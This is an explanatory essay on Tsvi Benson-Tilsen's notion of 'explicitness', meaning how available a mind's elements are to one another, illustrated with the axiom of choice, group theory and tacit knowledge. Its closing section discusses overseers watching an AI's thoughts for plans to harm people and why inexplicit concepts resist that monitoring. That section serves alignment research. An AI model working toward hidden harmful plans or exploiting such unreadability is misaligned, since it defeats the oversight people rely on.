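# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Explicitness": when the parts of a mind are available to one another

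## What makes an element of a mind explicit

Explicit knowledge ordinarily means knowledge that a person can recall when asked and put into words (Kirsh 2009, *Knowledge, Explicit vs Implicit*). Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Explicitness* (2023) uses the term more broadly. An element of a mind is explicit to the degree that the mind's other elements can use it when there is reason to, and putting it into words is only one such use.

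Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as tsvibt, finished the essay on March 3, 2023 and crossposted it from a personal blog to the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish work in progress. According to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, the author joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, in June 2017 and worked there on the foundations of rational agency. On the funding site Manifund, Benson-Tilsen lists alignment as past work and human intelligence enhancement as current work. The essay proposes a concept and gives many examples, but has no experiments or proofs, and Benson-Tilsen notes at the top that the ideas "require more explication". Several companion essays from the same months carry a similar caution that they are closer to research notes than to exposition and that terms may shift from one to the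 next.

### Minds, elements and new structure

The basic term in all of these essays is "element", which Benson-Tilsen (2022) defines in *Structure, creativity, and novelty* as "anything that combines to constitute the mind". Examples include concepts, skills, memories, goals, emotions, grammar and data. Benson-Tilsen does not separately define a mind, but classes evolution and automated proof search as "creative non-minds" because they produce new structures without having the context in which those structures could do their full work. A mind, then, seems to be a context of that kind. The term "element" is admittedly loose. For instance, "doing task X" counts as an element, but it makes little sense to ask whether "doing task X" takes part in doing a task. General statements about elements, including the definition of explicitness, hold only where they make sense.

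Novelty is structure that is new to a mind, and Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, describes four ways it can relate to what was already there. If the mind is compared to a language, a new word is *endosystemic* (within the system) because it joins the existing words and obeys the same grammar. A grammatical innovation is *diasystemic* (across the system) because it changes how a great many existing words combine. A scientific jargon is *parasystemic* (beside the system) because its terms are tightly connected to each other but only loosely to everyday speech. A foreign language that speakers merely encounter is *ectosystemic* (outside the system), connected to their own by a narrow channel if at all. Geometrically, a new word is a step along one axis, and a grammatical change is a diagonal step along many axes at once. The four kinds are overlapping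 regions, not strict categories. Benson-Tilsen's essay *the voyage of novelty* gives the sub-skill of opening a car door as an example of endosystemic novelty in a mind, and a habit like "investigate boundaries", applied automatically in all sorts of situations, as an example of diasystemic novelty.

For a mind, all structure starts out like the foreign tongue. Nothing in the mind can relate to it yet, so it is fully inexplicit. But which of the four positions a new element ends up in doesn't determine how explicit it becomes. The sequence of motions someone uses to unlock their front door fits neatly among their other skills, and could change part by part if the keys moved to another pocket, yet most people have never spelled it out, even to themselves. Conversely, Benson-Tilsen points out that some people meet Bayesian epistemology (the practice of treating beliefs as probabilities and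 updating them on evidence) as a fully stated idea and then deliberately spread it through all their thinking, which makes it both diasystemic and explicit.

### The definition, and the trouble with "suitable"

An element is explicit, on the essay's definition, when it is "available to relate to other elements when suitable".

An element of a mind is available if other parts of the mind could use it, whether or not they do. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Possibilizing vs. actualizing*, distinguishes making something possible from doing it. For example, a competitive Rubik's cube solver works out the moves before turning a face, and someone who coins a word makes certain thoughts expressible before anybody expresses them. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure the distinction is real, since making something possible always involves actually doing something. This seems to be a minor problem for explicitness,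 because one can ask whether a name or an index exists without deciding whether building it counted as doing something.

"Relate" is very broad. Benson-Tilsen lists ten things that availability includes: an available element is visible, applicable, informative, copyable, tunable, directable, modifiable, predictable, combinable and interoperable. The essay doesn't group them, but they can be sorted into four kinds, illustrated here by a commuter's knowledge of the way to the office (not one of the essay's examples). Visible, informative and predictable concern whether the rest of the mind can *read* the element. The commuter notices the knowledge is there when a visitor asks for directions, can answer a question about the third turning, and can say where the route comes out without walking it. Applicable, directable and copyable concern whether the mind can *use* the element elsewhere, such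 as by reusing the first half of the route to reach the dentist. Tunable and modifiable concern whether the mind can *change* it, such as by altering one stretch when a bridge closes without having to replace the whole habit. Combinable and interoperable concern whether the mind can *join* it to other elements, as when the commuter combines the route with a bus timetable. Someone who walks to work on autopilot may arrive on time even if their knowledge of the route has little of nearly all ten properties.

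The qualifier "when suitable" limits which connections are required. Without it, a person's knowledge of how to tie a shoelace would count as inexplicit because it has no connection to their beliefs about tax law. The qualifier is meant to pick out connections that ought to exist but don't. In *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, Benson-Tilsen (2022) describes someone holding an object that is heavier on one side. Their grip adjusts to stop the object from turning, so in some sense they have the information that its weight is uneven. A moment later, they go by its symmetrical look and push it too far over the edge of a table, and it falls. In another example from the same essay, a small child who can pick up a toy car with one hand still tries to climb into it.

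The definition's main weakness is that Benson-Tilsen never defines "suitable". Everyone agrees about what was missing in those examples, but in general people won't. Two observers could agree about every relation that a mind's elements could enter into and still disagree about how explicit the elements are, because they differ over which of those relations are worth having. Inspecting the connections more closely won't settle the disagreement, since any measure of explicitness depends on that value judgment.

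The essays contain the beginnings of two answers. The first is in the coherence essay, where Benson-Tilsen asks how far a mind shares its elements with one another "when that would be useful". This is the closest the essays come to a definition. "Useful" presumably means useful for whatever the mind is doing or will come to do. The future uses are a problem because nobody can list them in advance, yet Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *the fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, treats applications of an element that nobody has yet found as signs that it is inexplicit.

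The other answer is that the word is meant to be normative. In *Provisionality*, an essay finished four days after "Explicitness", Benson-Tilsen (2023) calls an element provisional when it is suitable to treat it as open to revision, and says that this describes "right" behavior, not what a mind in fact does. If a mind later revises the element, that is some evidence that it should have been open to revision all along. Applied to explicitness, this would give a rough test: if someone eventually connects two elements and the connection proves worthwhile, that is evidence that they had been inexplicit for each other. But this evidence is available only after the connection is made, and the standard of rightness remains unstated.

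Some comparisons of explicitness are still possible without a theory of suitability. Let *A* be the set of relations that an element is available for, and *S* the set that would be suitable. Explicitness then depends on how much of *S* lies inside *A*. If a change adds relations to *A* and removes none, the element is at least as explicit as before, whatever *S* contains. Judging a change that adds some relations and removes others requires weighing one suitable relation against another. Benson-Tilsen doesn't describe explicitness in terms of these sets, and gives no weights.

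### How elements become more explicit

Benson-Tilsen calls making an element more explicit "explicitizing", and most of the methods the essay lists are everyday ones. When a person names something, the word and the thing each bring the other to mind. This connects situations in which the thing matters, even if nothing else connected them before. Describing the thing in a full sentence goes further, because the sentence breaks it into familiar words that already have their own connections. Drawing it lets the person take in its overall shape visually, and keeps details on paper that they would otherwise forget. An index makes it possible to get from one element to another, without adding new knowledge. An analogy matches part of the structure of two things, and where they match, what the mind understands about either can carry over to the other.

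These methods mostly add routes to the element without changing it, whereas separating entangled parts changes the element itself. The essay's best example of such separation comes from genetics. A single gene often affects several traits of an organism. A mutation in it may then improve one trait and damage another, so selection can't improve the first without harming the second. Evolution sometimes separates these effects, for example when duplicate copies of the gene come to be active in different places. Each copy then affects fewer traits, and selection can adjust it for its own function. The gene has become more explicit in the sense of "tunable" and "modifiable", although no mind, words or awareness are involved, which shows how far the concept has moved from ordinary usage.

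Explicitizing can also stop partway. Benson-Tilsen compares its early stages to a blind man touching an elephant's tail, and gives the example of ancient Greek mathematicians, who had grasped part of the algebraic geometry that came with Descartes.

### The axiom of choice

The essay's fullest historical example is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians used for years before anyone stated it. In the plain version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, the axiom is that for any collection of nonempty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member from each. For a finite collection, this follows from the usual set theory without an extra axiom. For an infinite collection, a rule may be enough. Given infinitely many pairs of real numbers, for example, one can choose the smaller number from each. But for infinitely many pairs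 of arbitrary *sets* of real numbers, it is far from obvious what the rule could be, so someone who says "choose one from each" is assuming that a set of such choices exists.

Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, assumed the axiom of choice without noticing. Benson-Tilsen quotes the historian Gregory Moore, whose book on the axiom describes Cantor making an infinite sequence of arbitrary choices without recognizing that no rule for them was possible. According to EBSCO's reference article, many mathematicians of the era made infinitely many arbitrary selections, including some in which each choice depended on earlier ones. Their proofs relied on the assumption, but no one could question it or ask which results depended on it.

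The axiom of choice was made explicit because another claim lacked a proof. Cantor held, as a law of thought, that every set can be well-ordered, meaning its members can be arranged so that every nonempty subset has a first member. According to *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025), his contemporaries didn't simply accept this, and he looked for a proof. An attempt in the 1890s failed, as Martin-Löf recounts in *100 years of Zermelo’s axiom of choice*. Ernst Zermelo succeeded in a letter to David Hilbert dated September 24, 1904. He openly stated the assumption that every nonempty subset of a set can be associated with a "distinguished" member of that subset. The ordering then follows by taking the distinguished member of the whole set as first, the distinguished member of what remains as second, and so on without end.

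Once the axiom was on paper, mathematicians could attack it, work out what depended on it, and ask how it related to the rest of set theory, none of which they could have done with an assumption nobody had stated. Hilbert later called it the axiom most attacked in the mathematical literature up to that time (quoted in Moore 1982, *Prologue*). Baire, Borel and Lebesgue objected that it doesn't indicate how to make the choices, and that one may assert that an object exists only if one can define it uniquely. Zermelo answered in 1908 by restating the axiom without mentioning choosing and writing down the other assumptions behind the 1904 proof, which produced the first explicit axiom system for set theory. Others worked out which important theorems depended on the axiom. In 1924 Banach and Tarski derived from it that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into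 two balls of the original size. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel proved that adding the axiom to the rest of set theory introduces no contradiction if there was none before, and in 1963 Paul Cohen proved that the rest of set theory doesn't imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the whole chronology.

The case is a good example of a mind using an element and getting results from it while the element stays unavailable to nearly everything else in that mind. The mind here is a community of mathematicians, which Benson-Tilsen's loose notion of a mind seems to allow. The case does less to justify the new definition, because the ordinary one fits it just as well, since the assumption was unspoken until Zermelo stated it. It also leaves the question of suitability open. In hindsight, nearly any mathematician would agree that the axiom's links to other theorems were worth uncovering. Lebesgue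 in 1905 might have agreed but still denied that it was suitable to *apply* the axiom to anything.

### Group theory

The second case shows the difference between the two definitions more clearly. Évariste Galois related whether a polynomial equation can be solved by a formula to the permutations of its roots that preserve the algebraic relations among them. Felix Klein related the structures studied in a geometric space to the transformations that preserve those structures. Both wrote their ideas down, so nothing was tacit in the usual sense. On Benson-Tilsen's account, however, the two ideas were not yet related to each other. Each collection of permutations or transformations was tied to the particular things it acted on, and what the collections had in common was not yet explicit.

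A small example, which is not in the essay, shows the common part. The equation *x*⁴ − 5*x*² + 6 = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Swapping √2 with √3 breaks the relation (√2)² = 2. Only four permutations preserve every relation with rational coefficients: leaving everything alone, swapping √2 with −√2, swapping √3 with −√3, and doing both swaps. A rectangle that isn't a square also has four motions that map it onto itself: leaving it alone, flipping it left to right, flipping it top to bottom, and doing both flips, which is a half turn. In both lists, doing any item twice returns everything to the start, and combining any two of the three items that move something gives the third. A mathematician who knows only roots and one who knows only rectangles both work with this pattern, but neither can use the other's results.

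The general idea of a group drops the roots and the rectangle and keeps the pattern of how the moves combine. A theorem about groups then has to be proved only once. For instance, if some of the moves in a finite group form a group by themselves, their number divides the total number of moves, whether the group comes from an equation or a figure. Benson-Tilsen insists that this kind of abstraction adds content, and the later history of the axiom of choice supports this. In 1922 Abraham Fraenkel used groups of permutations to show that a version of set theory doesn't imply the axiom. His proof starts with infinitely many "atoms", indistinguishable objects without members, sorted into pairs. The permitted shuffles may swap the two atoms within any pair but do nothing else. The proof admits only sets that finitely many atoms pin down, meaning that any permitted shuffle that leaves those atoms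 in place also leaves the set unchanged. The set's members must meet the same condition, as must their members, and so on down. Suppose an admitted function chose one atom from every pair. Some pair would contain none of the finitely many atoms that pin the function down. Swapping only the atoms of that pair would leave the function unchanged but move the atom it chose, which is a contradiction. Cohen's proof for standard set theory used permutation and symmetry in essentially Fraenkel's form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

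Neither Galois nor Klein had such a use in mind. This is the strongest point in favor of thinking in terms of availability, but it also makes the earlier difficulty sharper. An observer in 1872 trying to say how inexplicit the idea of a group still was would have had to count its relation to a branch of mathematics that barely existed.

### Losing explicitness

Elements can also become less explicit. Benson-Tilsen's example of this inexplicitizing is a computer password. When the password was new, Benson-Tilsen could easily say it aloud but typed it slowly. With practice, the typing became automatic and Benson-Tilsen mostly lost the ability to say it. The password itself hasn't changed and still opens the computer, but it is no longer available for saying aloud, entering on an unfamiliar keyboard, or checking against a rule about how many digits a password needs.

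Whether losing the ability to say a password makes it less explicit depends, again, on which relations count as "suitable". A person who never has to say the password aloud has little reason to want it available to speech, and has some reason not to, for security. On that view, no suitable relation has been lost and the password is as explicit as it ever was. Benson-Tilsen calls it inexplicitized without comment, which assumes that being able to say it was worth something.

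A new way of thinking can disturb many elements at once, whereas forgetting and habit work on one at a time. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of someone who adopts a strict discipline of not lying to themselves. Suppose this person used to get through long tasks with the help of a confident prediction, "I'll have it done by Friday", which was not quite honest but tended to come true because they believed it. Monday's work and Thursday's work both relied on the prediction that the rest would get done. Under the new discipline, the person can't honestly make that prediction, so the skills for Monday's work and Thursday's work no longer connect, although each is intact. They have become inexplicit for each other, at least until the person finds an honest way to coordinate them.

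The discipline is a case of diasystemic novelty, which Benson-Tilsen expects to break old connections and to be hard to make explicit. Such novelty bears on much of the mind, so many relations have to be opened up before it is fully explicit. It doesn't fit the existing ways in which elements connect, so it can't rely on them the way a new word relies on existing grammar. And because it affects so many elements, adjusting it to suit one is liable to disrupt others, as with the gene that affects several traits. These are reasons to expect a tendency, but no measurements support them. They explain why a large change in how a mind thinks could leave it more capable in the long run but, for a while, less able to connect what it already had.

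## Degrees of explicitness, and how it differs from possession, coherence and tacit knowledge

Explicitness comes in degrees, since an element can be available to some parts of a mind but not others. Benson-Tilsen claims, with little argument, that making an element available for one relation usually makes it available for several more. The methods of explicitizing suggest a reason. Suppose a cook invents a name for the moment just before caramel burns, in order to warn an apprentice. The cook can then also write it into a recipe, or ask whether browning butter has a moment like it, because the name connects the moment to everything in the cook's mind that already works with words.

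There are exceptions. Practice made Benson-Tilsen's password available to his fingers but less available to speech. The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, observes that a pianist can paralyze himself by concentrating on his fingers. Attending to the movements seems to make them unavailable for the performance. The pianist is probably the weaker counterexample, because availability concerns what a mind can do, and he can stop concentrating on his fingers and play again.

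The psychologists Dienes and Perner (1998) describe a more systematic exception in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*. A reasoning system that knows all humans are mortal can store this as a general statement and consult it when needed, or it can have a procedure that adds "mortal" whenever someone enters a human into its database. The procedure is efficient because it needs no search, but the system can't use it to think about the rule without applying it, or to check whether the rule is true. If turning statements into procedures commonly involves this trade-off, the correlation that Benson-Tilsen expects will be weakest for well-practiced skills.

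Benson-Tilsen also mentions "proportional explicitness", the share of a mind's elements that a given element is available to relate to. Explicitness, by contrast, counts only suitable relations. As an example that is not in the essay, suppose an element has good reason to relate to 4 of the 9 other elements in a mind, and can relate to 3 of those 4 and to nothing else. If all relations matter equally, its explicitness is 3/4 and its proportional explicitness is 3/9. Adding 9 elements that have nothing to do with it leaves its explicitness at 3/4 but lowers its proportional explicitness to 3/18.

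Benson-Tilsen suspects that the share might never approach 1, however long a mind grows, because the mind may keep adding parasystemic novelty, which, like a scientific jargon, connects only loosely to everything else. Benson-Tilsen suggests that for most people, everyday physics, Newtonian mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics are separate subsystems of this sort. A low share may therefore be harmless, but growth can also lower explicitness itself. If 4 of the 9 new elements in the toy case had been relevant but unavailable, the element's explicitness would have dropped from 3/4 to 3/8 without any change in the element.

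### Having an element, and using elements together

In Benson-Tilsen's terms, a mind possesses an element to the extent that it can do the tasks which that element makes possible in some mind. A human brain possesses the structure of neurons because it uses neurons for what they are good for, even if the person has never heard of them. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point in an earlier essay, where the genome contains a map of the adult body in the sense that it guides the building of every organ. The growing embryo can use this map, but it isn't available to the brain, so people aren't born knowing what organs they have.

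Taken literally, the phrase "in some mind" would include tasks that few minds can do. The structure of neurons makes it possible for a pharmacologist who understands them to design a drug that blocks a particular signal, so everyone else's brain would possess neurons only slightly. Benson-Tilsen avoids this by limiting possession to the low-hanging fruit, meaning tasks that are fairly easy for a mind once it has the element. Full explicitness would also prepare the mind for harder tasks, including those that only come up in new situations or that require other elements to change first. Possession is in this sense a shortsighted version of explicitness, and Benson-Tilsen expects the two to converge in a mind that keeps growing and changing its elements as suitable.

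In the meantime, possession and explicitness can differ greatly. A programmer who reorganizes some code without changing what it does leaves the program's possession of its ideas unchanged, but may make those ideas much easier to reuse. Benson-Tilsen calls an extreme case "possession by proxy". Someone who hires a plumber gets the pipes fixed, although none of the plumber's knowledge is available to the rest of the customer's mind.

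Possession concerns one element at a time, whereas coherence concerns how well elements work together. Coherence requires that the elements actually work together, while explicitness requires only that they could easily do so. Benson-Tilsen asks whether someone who can picture how to undo a stretch or a rotation will also know how to solve the matching linear equation. If the person does solve it that way, the two pieces of knowledge cohere. If they could easily have done so but didn't think of it, the pieces were explicit for each other but did not cohere.

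Coherence implies some explicitness, since whatever is actual is also possible, but coherence can increase while explicitness decreases. In Benson-Tilsen's best example, a programmer has code that almost does a new job, can't see a clean way to build on it, and hacks the new feature into the middle. To fill in the details, suppose the old function added up the prices on an invoice, and the new version also converts foreign currencies. Every part of the program that calls the function must now supply an exchange rate, even for an invoice entirely in dollars, and anyone reading the function has to work out that the adding doesn't depend on the rate. The program is more coherent because it does more than before, but the simple idea of adding up prices is harder to find, reuse or change. This can happen because the relations a mind actually uses are a subset of those available to it, and the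 subset can grow while the larger set shrinks.

### What follows logically from what

In logic, a proposition is implicit in a set of statements when they imply it but don't include it. For example, "Bob is a bachelor" implies that Bob is unmarried, and divisibility by four implies evenness. Benson-Tilsen counts all such cases as inexplicitness, because stating the consequence would let the mind do more with it. Deduction can make these consequences explicit, but it doesn't help in many other cases of inexplicitness. If someone can type a password but not recall it, they can't deduce it from their other beliefs.

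Dienes and Perner also use the bachelor example. They argue that a person can explicitly know that a man is a bachelor without explicitly knowing that he is unmarried, because the concept "bachelor" stands for a combination of properties without representing each one separately.

However, counting every unstated consequence as inexplicit seems too strong. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, and most are useless, such as "Bob is unmarried or it is raining in Lima". The words "when suitable" exclude those. But even a useful consequence may already be available. Anyone who knows what a bachelor is can immediately say that Bob is unmarried if asked, whereas mathematicians may need a century to find a theorem that their axioms imply just as strictly. Explicitness depends on how hard the step is, which logical implication doesn't measure. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "explication",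 which replaces a vague concept with an exact one, is a narrow kind of explicitizing, since storing something in memory also makes it more explicit but doesn't make it more exact.

### Is there such a thing as non-explicit understanding?

The essay's boldest claim is that there is no separate "non-explicit understanding", only understanding that is not yet explicit in every way. People ordinarily speak as if the understanding a person can state were a different kind from the understanding that shows in what they do, so it seems possible to have the first and lack the second. For Benson-Tilsen, "getting some intuition" for a formula is further explicitizing.

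The essay's mathematical example is the Lefschetz number, which comes from topology, the study of properties that survive continuous deformation. Let *f* be a continuous map that sends each point of a space *X* to a point of *X*. Topologists associate with *X* a series of vector spaces, *H*₀, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, which roughly record its separate pieces, its loops around holes, its enclosed cavities and their higher-dimensional analogues. The map *f* induces a linear map on each of these, and trₖ is the trace of the one on *H*ₖ, meaning the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix. The Lefschetz number is then

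Λ(*f*) = tr₀ − tr₁ + tr₂ − tr₃ + …

Benson-Tilsen can define the terms but doesn't "really know what the expression means". In particular, it doesn't suggest the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem to him. By that theorem, if the number isn't zero, *f* leaves at least one point where it was. This holds for a large class of spaces, including spheres of every dimension.

The surface of a ball is a good place to see what is missing, although Benson-Tilsen doesn't work through it. The surface is all one piece, so *H*₀ has one dimension, and every map acts on it as multiplication by 1. Every loop on the surface can shrink to a point, so *H*₁ is zero and contributes nothing. *H*₂ has one dimension, and *f* multiplies it by a whole number called the degree, which is the net number of times *f* wraps the surface around itself, with a minus sign for wrapping it inside out. Nothing remains above that. The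 formula has shrunk to

Λ(*f*) = 1 + degree of *f*.

The identity map, which fixes every point, has degree 1, so its Lefschetz number is 2. Continuous deformation doesn't change the degree, so any map that can be deformed into the identity also has Lefschetz number 2 and must fix some point. This means that however someone slides and stretches the surface of a ball over itself, some point ends up where it began. The antipodal map, which sends each point to the one directly opposite, is three reflections in a row. Each reflection has degree −1, so the antipodal map also has degree −1, and its Lefschetz number is 0. It has no fixed points, since no point is opposite itself. But a map with Lefschetz number 0 can still have fixed points. The reflection that swaps the northern and southern halves of the ball also has degree −1, and it fixes every point on the equator.

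Someone who has worked through this can tell from the degree of a map on the sphere whether it must have a fixed point, and knows not to conclude too much from a zero. They couldn't have got this from the formula alone. But everything they added was a statement or a calculation, and they never needed a different kind of knowledge, so the example supports Benson-Tilsen so far.

Benson-Tilsen also explains why the missing part can feel like a separate kind of understanding. Being explicit in one way often goes along with being explicit in another. Someone who can state a formula can usually use it, because they reached it by working with the things it describes. A person who hears it from somebody else gets it "in the wrong order", with the statement first and the uses later, if at all. Someone who reaches a formula by manipulating symbols may be in the same position. On this account, labels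 like "non-explicit" are rough ways to track which tasks a person's knowledge is good enough for. An element that someone possesses but can't state is useful for different tasks than a formula they can state but don't possess.

The orange-peeling example is less favorable. Someone tells Benson-Tilsen to keep the loose peel tangent to the orange, so that it doesn't bend too far and break off, forcing a restart. Benson-Tilsen now knows the idea but can't yet peel oranges that way. According to the essay, the advice is available to speech but not yet to the hands, and practice makes it available to them. But practice may well supply things that were never in the advice, such as how hard to pull and how the peel feels just before it tears. If so, the person has acquired a second element, and it's misleading to say that the first has become more explicit. Benson-Tilsen could answer that the element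 was the whole skill all along, and that the advice made only a small part of it available. Elements are defined too loosely to rule that answer out. But then almost any learning could count as making some larger element more explicit, and that description would be true only because of how one counts elements.

### Knowledge that won't go into words

Polanyi gives a similar example with a more exact rule. A cyclist tipping to one side can recover by steering a curve toward that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody learns to ride by memorizing this. Likewise, a person wearing spectacles that swap left and right knows exactly how to correct for them but is still helpless for days. Polanyi infers that a stated rule is useless until someone knows it tacitly, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable" because all knowledge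 is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with much of this. The essay gives learning to ride a bicycle as an example of inexplicitness, because what one has learned may be hard to put into words. It also distinguishes possessing a formula from being able to state it. But Benson-Tilsen sees the unstated part as a shortfall that further explicitizing could reduce, while Polanyi sees it as the foundation that makes any statement usable. Polanyi describes a learner driver who has memorized the manual. As the learner improves, the text moves to the back of the mind and a skill almost entirely replaces it. To Polanyi, the explicit knowledge becomes effective by becoming tacit. On Benson-Tilsen's scale, the knowledge has become available to the hands and feet, and perhaps less available for telling anyone else.

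The best argument for Polanyi's view is a regress. A statement has no effect until someone understands and applies it. If understanding it consisted only of having further statements, those would need understanding too, and so on without end. So at some point there must be an ability that isn't a statement. Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that even philosophers who think of the mind as a symbol-processing computer accept a version of this argument. They hold that some of the computer's rules have to be built into its workings, because otherwise it couldn't follow the written ones.

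Benson-Tilsen can grant all of this, since explicitness on the essay's definition doesn't require statements. A cyclist's sense of balance is fairly explicit if the cyclist can adjust it for ice or apply it to a scooter, even without describing it. Polanyi's example also partly undermines his point, because he did put into words what keeps a bicycle upright, which suggests that what can't be said depends on who is trying to say it. His explanation would help an engineer design a bicycle, though it doesn't help anyone ride one.

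Polanyi also cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't identify them when asked. This is good evidence that people can know things they can't report, but not that they could never learn to report them. The subjects could presumably learn to name the syllables if the experimenters told them what to look for.

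A harder case for Benson-Tilsen comes from the stereoscope, a device that shows each eye a slightly different photograph of the same scene. A person looking through it sees one scene with depth. If they take the pictures out and look at them with both eyes, the depth vanishes. Polanyi (1965), in *The Structure of Consciousness*, concludes that going back to the clues behind a tacit inference undoes the inference. If much of thinking works like this, some elements can't be available in every suitable way at once. As with the pianist, one could reply that the mind can still make the inference and examine its clues at different times. But some tasks might need both together, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't say whether an element's relations have to be available at the same time for it to be fully explicit.

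### One scale or several

David Kirsh's account of explicitness is the closest to Benson-Tilsen's. Kirsh proposed in 1990 that information is explicit to the extent that a mind can readily access and use it, as measured by how much computation this takes. The numeral "5" gives the number five at once. "The fifth root of 3125" gives it less explicitly, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" less explicitly still, although a mind that had memorized the powers of five might find either easy. Like Benson-Tilsen, Kirsh treats explicitness as a matter of degree that depends on the mind in question and isn't tied to language. His account also covers the bachelor example, since deducing "Bob is unmarried" takes almost no computation, while deducing the century-long theorem takes a great deal.

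Steiner quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds a similar view, as arguing that explicitness has two dimensions: how easily a mind can use information, and in how many ways. A practiced typist's password is very easy to use but has only one use, while a half-remembered proof may take an hour to reconstruct and then help with a dozen problems. Benson-Tilsen's single scale doesn't determine which of these is more explicit, and the question probably has no useful answer.

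Steiner rejects this whole family of views. One of his objections is that they don't distinguish information that a mind *could* access from information that it *is* accessing, when only the latter is explicit in his view. Benson-Tilsen can reply that the essay deliberately uses explicitness for what is possible and coherence for what is actual. Steiner also objects that these views wrongly exclude explicit information in the early stages of vision, which has a distinct physical form but which few other processes can use. On this second objection the two are probably asking different questions, since Steiner wants to know how a brain stores information and Benson-Tilsen wants to know what the rest of the mind can do with it.

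Dienes and Perner raise the most serious difficulty for a single scale. They ask people who equate implicit knowledge with inaccessible knowledge, "Inaccessible in what way?" Any knowledge must be accessible somehow, or there would be no sign that it existed. They propose a series of layers instead, each of which requires the ones before it. Someone looking at a cat may represent only the property of being a cat. They may also represent that *this animal* is a cat, then that this is currently a fact and not make-believe, then that somebody knows the fact, and finally that they themselves know it.

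The layers help explain experimental results. People who are shown the word "butter" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "butter" when asked to name a milk product. But when asked which word just appeared, they can't say, at least without guessing. On Dienes and Perner's account, they have represented the property, "butter", but not the fact that a word with that property appeared on the screen. Representing the property is enough to influence which milk product they name, but reporting the word requires representing the fact. Benson-Tilsen's scale can describe this result as an element being available for one task and not for another, but it gives no reason to expect this pattern rather than the reverse.

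In return, the single scale applies more widely. Dienes and Perner analyze knowledge that something is so, which makes their layers hard to apply to a gene, a function in a program or a cyclist's balance, all of which Benson-Tilsen can discuss in the same terms. With the scale, one can also replace the vague complaint that someone "doesn't really get it" with a list of particular connections to look for. Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that being explicit in one way may imply being explicit in another also allows for layers like theirs, in which each layer requires the ones before it. Dienes and Perner could fairly answer that they have worked out which implications hold and how to test them, whereas Benson-Tilsen has only proposed that there are some.

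## Reading an AI's concepts when they are not explicit

Benson-Tilsen also concludes from the idea of explicitness that an element that is inexplicit for the mind that has it will tend to be hard for an outside observer to understand too. This observer watches an AI's thoughts to find out whether it is working toward a plan to harm people, and would ideally like to steer it as well.

The argument has three premises. First, making an element more explicit lets it relate to a wider range of elements. Second, such gains tend to occur together. Third, the observer has counterparts of many of the things the element can now relate to, which gives the observer more "surface area" for understanding the element. The essay barely states the third premise, but the argument depends on it.

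An example that is not in the essay is an experienced nurse who senses when a patient is about to get worse. As long as this sense only makes her check one bed more often, a visitor can learn little more than that she has it. Once she connects it to gray skin and fast breathing, the visitor can look for those signs too, ask her about a patient who has only one of them, and predict when she will worry. But if she connects it only to blood chemistry the visitor has never heard of, the visitor is no better off. Benson-Tilsen allows for an extreme version of this. If the languages two minds think in diverge permanently, one mind may make an element thoroughly explicit in its own terms without making it any more available to the other.

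An observer can sometimes read what is inexplicit in a mind. A neuroscientist can study the neurons in a brain in detail even if the brain's owner has never heard of neurons, because the scientist uses microscopes and chemistry rather than connections inside the owner's mind. Similarly, someone who can record everything that happens inside an AI might read things that the AI can't report.

This counterexample has limits, since knowing how neurons work doesn't tell the scientist what the owner plans to do tomorrow. Benson-Tilsen compares the harder task to watching the memory of a computer that is running a hash table, a way of storing data that makes any item quick to find. An observer who has never heard of hash tables has the complete record but doesn't know what to look for, and the record looks different each time the program runs.

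### Having a twin of someone else's thought

We sometimes understand another mind by having the same idea in our own. In Benson-Tilsen's *Gemini modeling* (2022), Alice comes down to breakfast and ignores the cupboard where she keeps her Cheerios. Then she notices green bananas on the counter, fetches a bowl and takes out the Cheerios. Presumably she thought the Cheerios had run out, inferred from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there were Cheerios after all. An observer who explains her behavior this way also has the proposition "there are Cheerios in the cupboard" in their own mind, with the same consequences for what to expect and do. By contrast, someone predicting where a tree will fall represents its weight and shape without having any part of a tree in their mind.

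An observer gemini models an element by having a twin of it, in a context that lets the twin work as fully and naturally as the original. The context matters as much as the twin. A human gene spliced into a mouse embryo can take on much of its usual role, but the same DNA in a laboratory copying machine can't. Replying to a reader, Benson-Tilsen adds that the twin has to be the same sort of thing as the original, and that the two would have to develop into the same thing if each mind investigated its own further. The twin doesn't have to match any particular list of connections.

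Explicitness should help with this because partial versions of an idea can differ in ways that complete versions don't. Suppose one herder can count only sheep and another can count only days. Neither has a close counterpart to the other's idea. As each makes counting available for more purposes, both approach the same idea of number. Benson-Tilsen claims more generally that the full range of an element's possible relations is "canonical", meaning the same for many minds, so elements that approach it should differ less. This is plausible for numbers and plain factual propositions, but less so for something like a sense of humor, whose worthwhile connections may depend on who has it.

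An observer who has the right twin may also not know when to use it. One reader of the Cheerios story thought that Alice had wanted bananas for a change, found that they weren't ripe, and settled for her usual breakfast. Benson-Tilsen conceded that this was reasonable. Both readers could gemini model every belief involved, but they disagreed about which ones Alice had.

### Conceptual Doppelgängers

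An observer who has correctly identified a concept may still miss much of what the mind knows about its subject, because the mind may also contain a conceptual Doppelgänger. Benson-Tilsen uses this term in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* for a second element that performs some of the same functions as the first without being visibly connected to it. Before astronomers realized that the morning star and the evening star were one object, their concepts of the two were Doppelgängers. Someone reading only their thoughts about the morning star would have missed what they knew about Venus as the evening star.

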